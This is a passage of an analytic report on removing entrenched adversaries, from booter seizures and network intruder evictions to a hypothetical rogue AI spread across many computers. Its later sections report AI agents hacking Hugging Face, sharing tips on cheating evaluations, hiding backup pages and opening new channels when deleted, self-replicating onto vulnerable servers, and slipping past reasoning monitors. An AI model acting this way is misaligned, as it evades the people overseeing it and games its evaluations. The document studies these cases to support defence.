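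The later rise in Hopscotch's attack count does not by itself show that the seizures backfired. The rise is measured against the earlier count, and attacks might have reached the higher level without any seizures. Stronger evidence would be attack counts that stayed above the model's forecast for months in several independent sources. The excess should also be larger in countries whose customers had relied on the seized booters. France might serve as a baseline, because its attack numbers usually move with those of Britain and Germany and the 2018 seizures had no detectable effect there.

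Attack counts alone could miss some kinds of backfire. If seizures pushed customers towards botnets that launch bigger attacks, the number of attacks could fall while the damage grew. To detect this, researchers would need to measure the size and duration of attacks, and include attacks that use methods honeypots do not record.

The evidence is mixed on whether the seizures also made booters harder to close. In the second wave, a smaller share of the seized domain names came from American companies, and operators reopened faster once they had a new name. But they took longer overall to return and kept few of their old visitors, and the whole market may have been moving away from American companies anyway. A fair test would compare the seized booters with similar ones that the police left alone. Vu and colleagues visited 207 booters every Monday for two years, so their records might allow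 this comparison.

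## Evicting a hidden intruder from a computer network

Unlike a booter operator, who has to advertise, a spy inside a company's or ministry's network depends on staying hidden. Staff who discover one compromised computer rarely know how many others there are. Unlike the police who seize booters, they own the network and can disconnect any machine in it, but they have to know which ones to disconnect.

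Incident responders, the specialists who investigate and repair such breaches, often wait to remove a skilled intruder until they have quietly worked out how far the intrusion extends. They then remove every foothold at once. A foothold is anything that lets the intruder stay or return, such as a malicious program, a stolen password or an altered router.

### The case for waiting

In September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States explained the rule in a joint advisory, AA20-245A. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) is one edition of it. The agencies advise victims to collect logs and other evidence first, then act in ways that don't alert the intruder. They list several hasty countermeasures as common mistakes.

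One of these mistakes is to block the intruder's servers too early. Suppose staff find a computer taking orders from an outside server and block the server's address. The intruder loses contact with the computer and can guess why. The defenders probably also know about any other foothold that uses the same server, but probably not about footholds that use different ones. The intruder can therefore work out from a single block which footholds to abandon and which to rely on.

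Defenders can alert the intruder without blocking anything. If they look up or visit the intruder's server, the intruder may notice. The intruder may also be reading email on the compromised network, so the agencies tell defenders to discuss the investigation some other way.

An intruder who has been warned can change methods. New servers are cheap, and once the intruder switches to one, defenders watching traffic to the old server can no longer see what the intruder is doing. Resetting one stolen password has a similar drawback, because a skilled intruder probably has several and may be able to create new accounts. The advisory therefore recommends planning password resets to cover all compromised accounts and devices. If the intruder may have reached the server that manages logins for a Windows network, staff have to reset one master account's password twice, because the system remembers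 the last two.

Acting too quickly can also destroy evidence. Some traces of an intrusion exist only in a computer's working memory, and staff who wipe the machine before copying that memory may lose clues to the intruder's other footholds. An intruder who has been alerted may delete more evidence or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

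An early block can therefore backfire by making the next intervention harder, because it removes only one of the intruder's footholds and leaves the defenders unable to see the rest. The agencies base this warning on professional experience. They don't say how often hasty action has ended badly, or compare victims who acted quickly with similar victims who acted slowly.

#### Removing everything at once

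If responders remove footholds one at a time, the intruder can replace them. Suppose there are ten footholds and responders remove two a day. If the intruder adds one a day, clearing them takes ten days, and if the intruder adds two, it never ends. Removing all ten at once leaves the intruder no foothold from which to create more.

This works only if the responders have found them all. If an intruder has n footholds and the search finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding every one is

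pⁿ.

If defenders have an independent 95% chance of finding each foothold, their chance of finding all of them is about 60% with ten footholds and about 21% with 30. In practice, these chances are not independent, since an intruder often reuses the same tools. Finding one foothold may reveal many others, but a search that can't detect a particular tool will miss every copy of it.

The US standards agency NIST also stresses a thorough search in its current guidance. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that if the search is superficial, an incident may continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching. They advise organisations to identify every affected machine and service. If a very sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown, the organisation may have to replace the hardware of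 all compromised systems.

### The State Department's email system, 2014–2015

In November 2014 the US State Department shut down its unclassified email system for a weekend to remove hackers working for a Russian spy agency. It said the shutdown was for maintenance. The Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*, an extract from a 2017 Washington Post report, quotes a former official who called this explanation a "cover story" meant to keep the Russians from realising what was coming.

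The defenders had tried to surprise the Russian intruders, but the intruders fought back. For about 24 hours, National Security Agency (NSA) staff cut the links between the malware and its control servers, and each time the intruders set up a new link. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, said that hackers normally fled when defenders found them, according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017).

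Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. Ledgett did not identify the country or the department and at first gave the wrong year. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that the NSA confirmed the corrected date but would not comment on the other details.

After cutting the links, the defenders could still follow the hackers because the NSA was spying on the hackers' own systems and could see them preparing their next moves. An allied intelligence agency had also broken into the security cameras in the hackers' workplace. Few victims have that kind of help, and without it the defenders would have had much more trouble finding each new link.

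According to the accounts from 2017, the NSA won. But in February 2015, three months after the shutdown, Yadron (2015) reported in The Wall Street Journal that investigators still saw signs of the hackers on the department's computers. Whenever investigators blocked a tool, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. *State Dept unclassified computer network back online* (Lee, 2015) reports that the department took parts of the network offline again in March, from a Friday to the following Tuesday, to improve its security.

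The November operation may have missed some footholds, or the hackers may have broken in again afterwards. The months of blocking tools one at a time resemble the "whack-a-mole" that the five agencies later advised against, and they show how an intruder can survive it. But they don't show that the November operation backfired. Nobody has published evidence that the hackers stole more afterwards than they would have if the department had left them alone, in which case they would presumably have gone on reading its email.

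Leaving the hackers in place also had risks, because a quiet investigation gives an intruder time to reach other networks. Unnamed officials said the hackers had used their access to the State Department to reach the White House (Hackett, 2015, *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*).

Secrecy may also matter less against an intruder who doesn't mind being seen. In August 2014, while investigating a breach at a US government agency, Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, noticed that Russian hackers were behaving differently. They knew his team was watching but stayed anyway, and they had begun to put less effort into hiding their traces. Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017) describes the State Department attack as a deliberate confrontation. Surprise still helps against such an opponent, because a warning would give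 them time to prepare other ways in, but hiding the investigation for months may gain little.

A successful eviction also doesn't keep a determined government out for good. In 2020, suspected Russian hackers stole thousands of State Department emails, according to Free Russia Forum's *Russia suspected of stealing thousands of State Department emails* (2021). It was the second known Kremlin-backed breach of the department's email server in under ten years.

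### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

A larger eviction began in 2024, after US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, was inside several American telephone companies. The group collected phone records and intelligence on senior officials. It compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with other agencies, says such hackers focus on the large routers that carry telephone companies' main traffic.

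#### Judging whether the group was gone

Officials at first refused to say that anyone had removed the group. At a briefing in December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said they could not be certain of an eviction because "we still don't know the scope of what they're doing". Cybersecurity Dive reported from the briefing that no compromised network was yet clear of the hackers, while Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that officials there had suggested some were. According to the National Law Review, CISA said it could not predict when the work would end, partly because the hackers had entered each company differently.

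Within weeks, AT&T and Verizon announced that the hackers were out. AT&T said only that it detected no activity by government-backed hackers "at this time" (The Washington Times, 2025). That is weak evidence of an eviction, because hackers who go quiet for a few months look the same as hackers who have left. Salt Typhoon had also erased logs, and many companies had not kept adequate ones.

Anne Neuberger, then a White House deputy national security adviser, proposed a different standard. She told reporters that officials would be more confident that the hackers were gone and would stay out once companies had made their networks defensible, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This standard doesn't require proof that no foothold remains, which may be impossible to get without logs. But a company can improve its defences against new break-ins without finding a foothold that is already there.

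By that standard, progress seemed slow. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* reports that the security company Censys counted internet-facing devices of four types that Salt Typhoon had reportedly exploited. The number had fallen by only 25% since October 2024, to just over 200,000. But the study covered the whole internet, not just telephone companies, and not every exposed device was vulnerable.

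Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, said investigators had too few known traces of the group to search for, so they could not confirm its removal. A serious search of even one telephone company could mean examining tens of thousands of devices. Many telephone networks combine old and new equipment from companies bought over decades, so an evicted intruder can often find another way in. Greene told reporters that officials had no "illusion" that the hackers would stay away, according to Fortune (2024).

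In 2025 Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the hackers in the telephone networks as "largely contained" and "dormant." He explains in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* that they were confined to the places they had already reached and were not actively stealing information. In NIST's terms, the intrusion had been kept from spreading (containment) but not removed (eradication), so the hackers could still have used their access for sabotage. Leatherman also said that the longer hackers hold a foothold, the more ways they can create to keep it, so waiting helps the hackers as well as the defenders.

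Some possible routes for Chinese hackers were openly visible. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite years of federal restrictions. One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't prove that the company helped the hackers, since internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners don't know its purpose.

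#### T-Mobile's severed cable

T-Mobile seems to have removed the hackers much more quickly. After months of searching for suspicious activity in 2024, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues traced an intruder to a router in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable. According to PhoneArena, they could have turned the router off remotely, but Simon preferred the certainty of cutting the cable.

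Cutting the hackers off limited what T-Mobile could learn about them. It later restarted the router in an isolated environment to study it, but by then they were gone. The company could do without that information because it had caught the intrusion early. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024) cites people familiar with the case, who said that the hackers had reached only a limited number of devices and that T-Mobile knew how they had got in and was highly confident that it had closed the route.

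The company reported that the hackers came in through a connection with another telecoms provider and never reached customers' calls or messages. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the report gives too little technical detail for outsiders to check this. If the account is right, it is compatible with the rule of patience, since a long search came before the cut and there was little left to find. It doesn't show that AT&T or Verizon could have removed the hackers by cutting a connection, because the hackers may have had many more footholds in those networks.

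### When responders isolate machines at once

Responders disconnect machines immediately when ransomware has begun to encrypt files. Suppose the ransomware encrypts ten computers a minute in a company with 1,000. If staff isolate the rest after five minutes, the company loses 50 computers, but if they watch for an hour, it loses 600. By contrast, a spy who has already read a ministry's email for six months gets about 8% more time to read it if responders wait two more weeks.

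Alerting the attackers also does less harm in the ransomware case. They have already revealed themselves by encrypting files and usually leave a ransom note, so they expect a response.

Partial action is also more useful against ransomware than against a spy. If staff disconnect 80 of 100 threatened computers in time, they save the files on those 80 even if they lose the other 20. If they remove 80 of a spy's 100 footholds, the spy may go on reading the same email through the other 20. As in the regrowth model, most of the gain against a spy comes from removing the last few footholds.

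Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software contain some attacks automatically, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. They also suggest authorising internet and cloud companies in advance to act on a victim's behalf. Some responders divert an attacker into a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch safely. The NIST guidance says that delaying containment in this way "can be dangerous", because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems, and advises responders to talk to their lawyers first.

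#### Choosing between the two rules

The choice depends on whether the intruder would do more harm while responders watch or after being warned. Watching allows serious harm when the attacker is destroying data, stealing money or spreading quickly. A warning is dangerous when the intruder has many unknown footholds and the skill to switch between them, but it does little harm if the intruder already knows about the investigation or has nowhere else to go. Responders also gain from waiting only while they are still learning something, and what they learn each day has to justify another day of harm.

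The right response depends on the stage of the attack as well as the kind of attacker. Criminals who use ransomware may explore a network before they encrypt anything. If responders find them at that stage, the criminals may set off the ransomware if responders wait too long, or if they block only one account and leave another open. The best response is probably to disconnect the most important systems and backups first, then search briefly and remove everything found. Nelson and colleagues say responders should consider factors including the stage of the attack, the importance of the affected systems and how easily the organisation could recover.

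Responders can also limit the damage while they search. The advisory suggests quietly reducing what a compromised account can do when responders need to avoid alerting the intruder, who might mistake the change for routine administration, at least for a while. But the advisory also says that organisations should immediately patch known weaknesses in internet-facing equipment, starting with the one the intruder used. This could alert an attentive intruder, so even the five agencies don't always put secrecy first.

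## What the cases share and how a rogue AI would differ

The same intervention often succeeded on one measure and failed on another, so some verdicts below have two parts. Each verdict compares the result with what would probably have happened without the intervention.

| Case | Assets removed | Assets missed | Time to recovery | How the adversary changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine interdiction | Shipments, boats and crews | Coca growers, other routes | Prices rose in the first two months of the boat strikes, later returned to normal | More routes, more cocaine hidden in legal cargo | Displacement |
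| Mexican cartel leaders | More than 25 leaders and 160 lieutenants | Gunmen, routes, would-be successors | Extra killings lasted from six months to over a year | Six major groups became 16 | Backfire in killings, unclear effect on cartels' strength |
| Sanctions on Russian oil | Western buyers, ships and insurers | Old tankers, buyers in Asia | Price discount more than halved by 2024 | Built a fleet that needs no Western services | Lasting damage to income, backfire for the next intervention |
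| Botnet takedowns | Command servers, domain names | Infected devices, spare channels, often the operators | From hours (Kimwolf) to never (GameOver Zeus) | Added new ways to reach infected machines | Recovery, or lasting damage when every channel closed |
| Booter seizures, 2022 | 48 websites, about half the market | The two largest websites | Median of 19 hours for sites that returned, about six weeks for attacks | Relied less on American companies | Recovery |
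| State Department hackers, 2014 | Links to the hackers' servers | Possibly some footholds | Signs of hackers three months later | Altered each tool slightly after a block | Recovery |

Mexico is the only case in which several studies with different baselines found that the main harm grew. Researchers and reporters probably pay more attention to dramatic failures than to quiet successes, so the table can't show how often partial action backfires.

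### Conditions behind the worst results

Missing many of an adversary's assets usually let the adversary recover, but did not alone make the intervention backfire. Whether the adversary could replace the lost assets mattered more than the share removed. The 2022 seizures closed about half of all booters but left the two that reported more than half of all attacks. Closing two companies in 1995 tripled the price of methamphetamine in the United States. The companies may have supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals, which producers could not quickly replace.

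Adversaries recovered quickly when they had spare capacity or could easily buy it. Booter operators needed only a new domain name, and Russia could hire tankers that had already carried Iranian oil. When the shadow fleet was full in June 2026, Russia had to go back to Western ships for some of its exports.

When demand survived, the activity returned more reliably than the organisation behind it. Cocaine buyers and booter customers found new suppliers. The Rustock botnet never returned, although spammers presumably still wanted its services.

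Long gaps between actions gave adversaries time to use what they had left. Booter attacks returned to normal within about six weeks of the first wave of seizures, but the second wave came 20 weeks after the first. Western governments waited almost three years between listing Garantex and seizing its domain.

These conditions explain recovery better than they explain backfire. In the two clearest cases of backfire, the intervention also gave people a reason to do something new. Rivals attacked Mexican cartels that had lost their leaders, and Russia built a substitute for services that the West had controlled. The operators of Kelihos only replaced what they had lost, and their botnet came back no stronger. But the six cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

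### What AI agents have done so far

No known AI system holds entrenched assets. The closest evidence comes from several incidents in 2026 and from tests of AI agents, which are models that can use computers and carry out long tasks on their own.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

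The motive was probably just to finish a task. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that companies reward agents for completing hard tasks with limited computing power, so an agent may take more computing power to finish the job. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model estimated that the company would catch a real one within days or at most weeks. The best internal models were also poor at strategy. When given plans for evading detection, half of them effective, they did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

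METR's reassurance applies to early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The reassurance also depends on the company noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

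In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. One model looked for money to pay for a phone number but failed to get it.

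Other developers and testers have reported similar incidents. Potter's *The OpenAI agents didn’t go rogue. They went out of scope, together* reports that a Meta model also gained unintended internet access during a test and exploited a weakness in another company's service. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

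Those reused accounts are a very small example of assets that outlast the agent that obtained them. But none of these incidents shows an AI keeping machines, money or accounts for its own long-term use while people tried to take them back. METR said in June that it knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Investigators could have missed something. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that came to light only in August. A search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

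### Two attempts to remove part of an AI swarm

People have already tried small-scale partial interventions against groups of AI agents. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents.

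According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a human moderator cleaned up the site's pages on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July. According to Nolan, it stopped after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had shut the agents down.

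The surge came two weeks after the first clean-up and may have happened because OpenAI started more agents, so it does not show that the clean-up backfired. The backup pages are better evidence of adaptation, because the agents made them in direct response to the deletions.

Inside OpenAI's own network, agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving messages for one another on a shared software service. Potter writes that OpenAI revoked their credentials, deleted the messages and rebuilt the service, but the agents had another channel within days. As with a botnet that has a spare channel, closing one route left the agents able to open another.

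The wiki agents seem to have lost everything at once when OpenAI stopped them, because they all depended on one company. Outside researchers kept finding traces of them elsewhere, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes activity on at least 12 more websites, some of it before or after the period in the original report. No moderator of a single site could have stopped all of this activity, but OpenAI could, as long as the agents ran on computers it controlled. If a rogue AI ran on other people's computers, there would be no central way to shut it down.

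### Why an AI might be harder to remove

#### Fast copying

A cartel cannot duplicate its best smuggler, but anyone with a suitable computer can run another copy of an AI model, because the model is a set of files. A model could copy itself without help only if it could find such a computer, take it over and install itself there.

In April 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI needs to copy itself. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but no model could do everything. In results from the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI found that models were best at obtaining computing power and money and still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

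A year after RepliBench, models could complete the whole sequence against easy targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, found a different weakness on each of the three targets and needed no human help after the first instruction.

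| Model performing the task | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model, whose files anyone can download. They did not copy themselves, because their developers keep the underlying files private.

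A rough calculation shows how such rates affect regrowth. Suppose every copy keeps trying to make another, each attempt takes h hours and a share p of attempts succeed. The number of copies then doubles every

h/log₂(1 + p) hours.

If each attempt takes an hour and 33% succeed, the copies double every 2.4 hours and recover from a 99% loss in about 16 hours. At a 6% success rate, which a larger Qwen model achieved on the third machine in a chain, recovery takes a little over three days. If a second strike came weeks after the first, as in the booter case, the population would already have fully recovered.

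That is fast compared with a drug cartel but not with ordinary malware, since the Mirai botnet at first doubled about twice as fast. The calculation also assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, though at the faster rate one copy would become about a thousand within a day, and each would need its own suitable server. The more important difference from Mirai may be that each AI copy can look for a new weakness if the old one stops working.

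The experiment had no defenders. Each server had one simple flaw and stored its own login details where the agent could find them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable targets to be the main obstacle outside the experiment. The experiment also did not test whether a copy could survive an attempt to remove it, which entrenchment requires.

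It also doesn't show that a model would try this on its own. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a Fudan University study in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Air and colleagues note that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone.

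#### Shared lessons and purpose

Criminal organisations lose knowledge when members go to prison, and their factions often fight over what is left. Copies of a rogue AI may have less trouble with both, because one copy can pass what it has learned to the rest as text, and copies with the same goal have no obvious reason to fight over succession.

The Hugging Face incident shows how far agents can already cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of that work.

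The example is more worrying in one way because the agents were not all copies of one model. A common problem was apparently enough to unite them. But their shared purpose was narrow. METR found that many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat, and the activity declined after many of their runs ended. Nobody knows whether agents with conflicting long-term aims would cooperate as readily.

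Cooperation also leaves evidence. The agents' messages gave investigators a detailed record of who had done what. A rogue AI that isolated its copies from each other to avoid leaving such a record would lose much of the benefit of having copies.

#### No need to earn a living

Several of the successful interventions relied on people's desire for money or fear of prison. For example, some booter operators quit after the 2018 seizures. A rogue AI has no family to support and cannot go to jail, and if it runs on stolen computers, their owners pay its running costs.

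A rogue AI would still need income if it had to rent computers. Air and colleagues put the cost of the hardware for a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, so running 1,000 copies all year would cost roughly $9–18 million. In a test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of four attempts. An AI that cannot pay for computing power has to steal it, which gives the owners a reason to investigate.

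### Why an AI might be easier to remove

#### Scarce hardware and human upkeep

Kimwolf could spread to more than a million cheap television boxes because its software was small. A capable AI model needs specialised chips called GPUs and far more memory. The larger Qwen model in the replication experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs that cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable hardware.

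A rogue AI could still use ordinary devices to store files or relay messages. But the copies that do the thinking would run on a limited number of powerful machines, which would be the hubs of its network. Removing those hubs could disable the system even if thousands of ordinary devices remained infected. The AI would also have little spare capacity, like the shadow fleet when it ran out of tankers.

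This advantage is shrinking. Air and colleagues point out that the smaller Qwen models can already run on powerful consumer graphics cards, and that capable models keep getting smaller while more organisations install GPUs. An AI might also replace itself with a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines, though it would probably lose some ability.

Data centres also depend on people, who supply electricity and cooling and replace broken parts. A rogue AI without robots or willing human helpers could not do this work. Still, technicians would keep maintaining an infected server if they did not know it was infected. Cutting the power to a whole data centre would also stop the legitimate services running there.

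#### Shared weaknesses

Identical copies of a rogue AI should have the same weaknesses, so a method that stops one might stop many. Members of a criminal network differ from one another, so an argument that persuades one dealer to quit may not persuade the next.

But identical files do not guarantee identical behaviour. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen model refused to cooperate in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third stage. Anthropic saw similar variation in an internal research model that halted its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same incident, it continued attacking in most runs. A weakness that could be exploited in 90% of copies would be very useful, but the other 10% could multiply again and might warn later copies about what had happened.

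#### No automatic replacement

Unlike a booter or a drug trafficker, a misaligned AI that pursues its own goal has no customers waiting for a replacement. If defenders removed every copy, the market forces that bring back drug routes would not bring it back.

A similar system could still appear if the developer repeated the mistake that produced the original, or if someone restarted a saved copy. Rogue AIs could also compete for machines. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models to hijack and use in a cryptocurrency-mining operation. If several such agents competed for the same GPUs, removing one could free machines for the others, as may have happened among botnets after the Rapper Bot seizure.

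#### A copy to study

Developers who still have an AI's files can rerun its decisions to see what would have changed them, which police cannot do with a cartel boss. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence in front of them and watched what they did. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

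Anthropic also used the transcripts to test its defences. Its newest blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but some monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Defenders could look for such gaps before confronting a rogue AI, without alerting it.

This works only if the copy in the laboratory resembles the one at large. A rogue AI might have retrained itself or switched to another model, and its notes and recent experience could change its behaviour even if its files were the same. The laboratory may also affect the result. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions from the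 test about how they would behave in the real world.

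## When to act against a rogue AI that holds distributed assets

Suppose a rogue AI runs on computers in many places, and the companies and governments responding to it can reach some of them now and more later. They have roughly three options. They can strike immediately with whatever they have, or prepare quietly and strike everywhere together, as incident responders often do with a hidden intruder. They can also start with narrow measures and move to broader ones if those fail. Sanctions scholars similarly disagree about whether pressure should be sudden or gradual, but software that copies itself could grow much faster than a fleet of tankers used to evade sanctions.

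### What waiting gains and loses

Waiting gives responders time to find more of the AI's machines and recruit the people who can switch them off, but it also gives the AI time to grow. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly either happens with a real rogue AI.

Suppose the AI runs on 1,000 machines and responders can reach 60% of them, so a strike today would leave 400. Over the next 20 days, the share they can't reach halves every five days as they prepare, falling from 40% to 2.5%. If the AI doubles its machines every ten days, it will have 4,000 by day 20, and a strike then will leave 100, a quarter as many as a strike today.

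More generally, the number of machines left by a strike on day t, divided by the number left by a strike today, is

2^(t/T − t/H),

where T is the AI's doubling time and H is the time in which preparation halves the unreached share. Waiting leaves fewer survivors only if H is shorter than T.

| AI's doubling time | Machines on day 20 without a strike | Left by a strike on day 0 | Left by a strike on day 20 |
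|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 days | 16,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 days | about 102,000 | 400 | about 2,500 |

If the number of machines the AI holds doubles every three days, waiting leaves it with about six times as many, so responders should act at once. The replication experiments on undefended servers implied doubling times of hours, too fast for any preparation to keep up. But growth would slow as suitable machines ran out, and further preparation might then be worthwhile again.

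An early strike also needs a follow-up. In the three-day case, the 400 survivors would grow to about 41,000 by day 20 if left alone, compared with the 2,500 machines that a single delayed strike would leave. But responders could strike again on day 20. If the first strike had not disturbed the preparations or changed the AI's behaviour, the second would also leave 2,500. The machines that neither strike can reach multiply at the same rate either way, unless removing the others frees scarce hardware for them. Between the strikes, the AI would have only 40% as many machines to do harm with as it would if responders had waited.

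In this simple model, striking twice is better than waiting if we ignore the resources the extra strike uses. The case for preparing quietly instead depends on the first strike warning the AI or teaching it something.

### If the AI detects the preparations

Preparation can also give a warning. Suppose the AI doubles every ten days, notices the preparations and changes its methods, so that a strike on day 20 reaches only 60% of its machines after all. That would leave 1,600 machines instead of 100. If q is the chance of detection, the average number left is

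100 × (1 − q) + 1,600 × q.

This equals 400, the same result as striking at once, when q is 20%. A daily detection risk of about 1.1% raises q to 20% in 20 days.

Preparing for ten days may be better than striking at once or waiting the full 20 days. A strike after ten days would leave the AI with 200 machines if it had not noticed the preparations and 800 if it had. At the same daily risk of detection, the average is about 260, compared with about 400 for either alternative. But the average may be the wrong measure. If responders could clean up 100 machines one by one but not 200, they might reasonably accept the longer wait.

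Each new partner gives responders access to more machines but also adds people who could reveal the plan. The AI may already know the general approach. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers train AI on practices for detecting malicious behaviour and on public discussion of how to counter it. Such training would not reveal a strike's date or targets.

The paper recommends assembling dedicated teams and resources before any AI escapes, and studying rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks. This early work is especially valuable because the AI does not grow in the meantime. If responders began with 97.5% coverage, they would have little reason to wait 20 days.

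### The incentive to strike first

An AI that expects a strike may attack before it comes. Political scientists have studied this problem between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a single betrayal may kill the victim.

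Let p_f be one side's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_s its chance if the other side does. Let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful settlement can hold without outside enforcement if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

For example, if going first raises a side's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, peace is impossible unless the combined costs of war are at least 30% of the stakes.

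Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has started many wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Such an advantage more plausibly makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer agreements are safe for both sides.

Preventive war seems to be more common. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because a rising one cannot credibly promise to respect today's terms once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces both kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. In one version of the model, a sufficiently patient state fights a rising rival if

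Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming increase in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20%, an expected increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A state that declines to strike first also causes a shift in power, because it gives its opponent the chance to do so.

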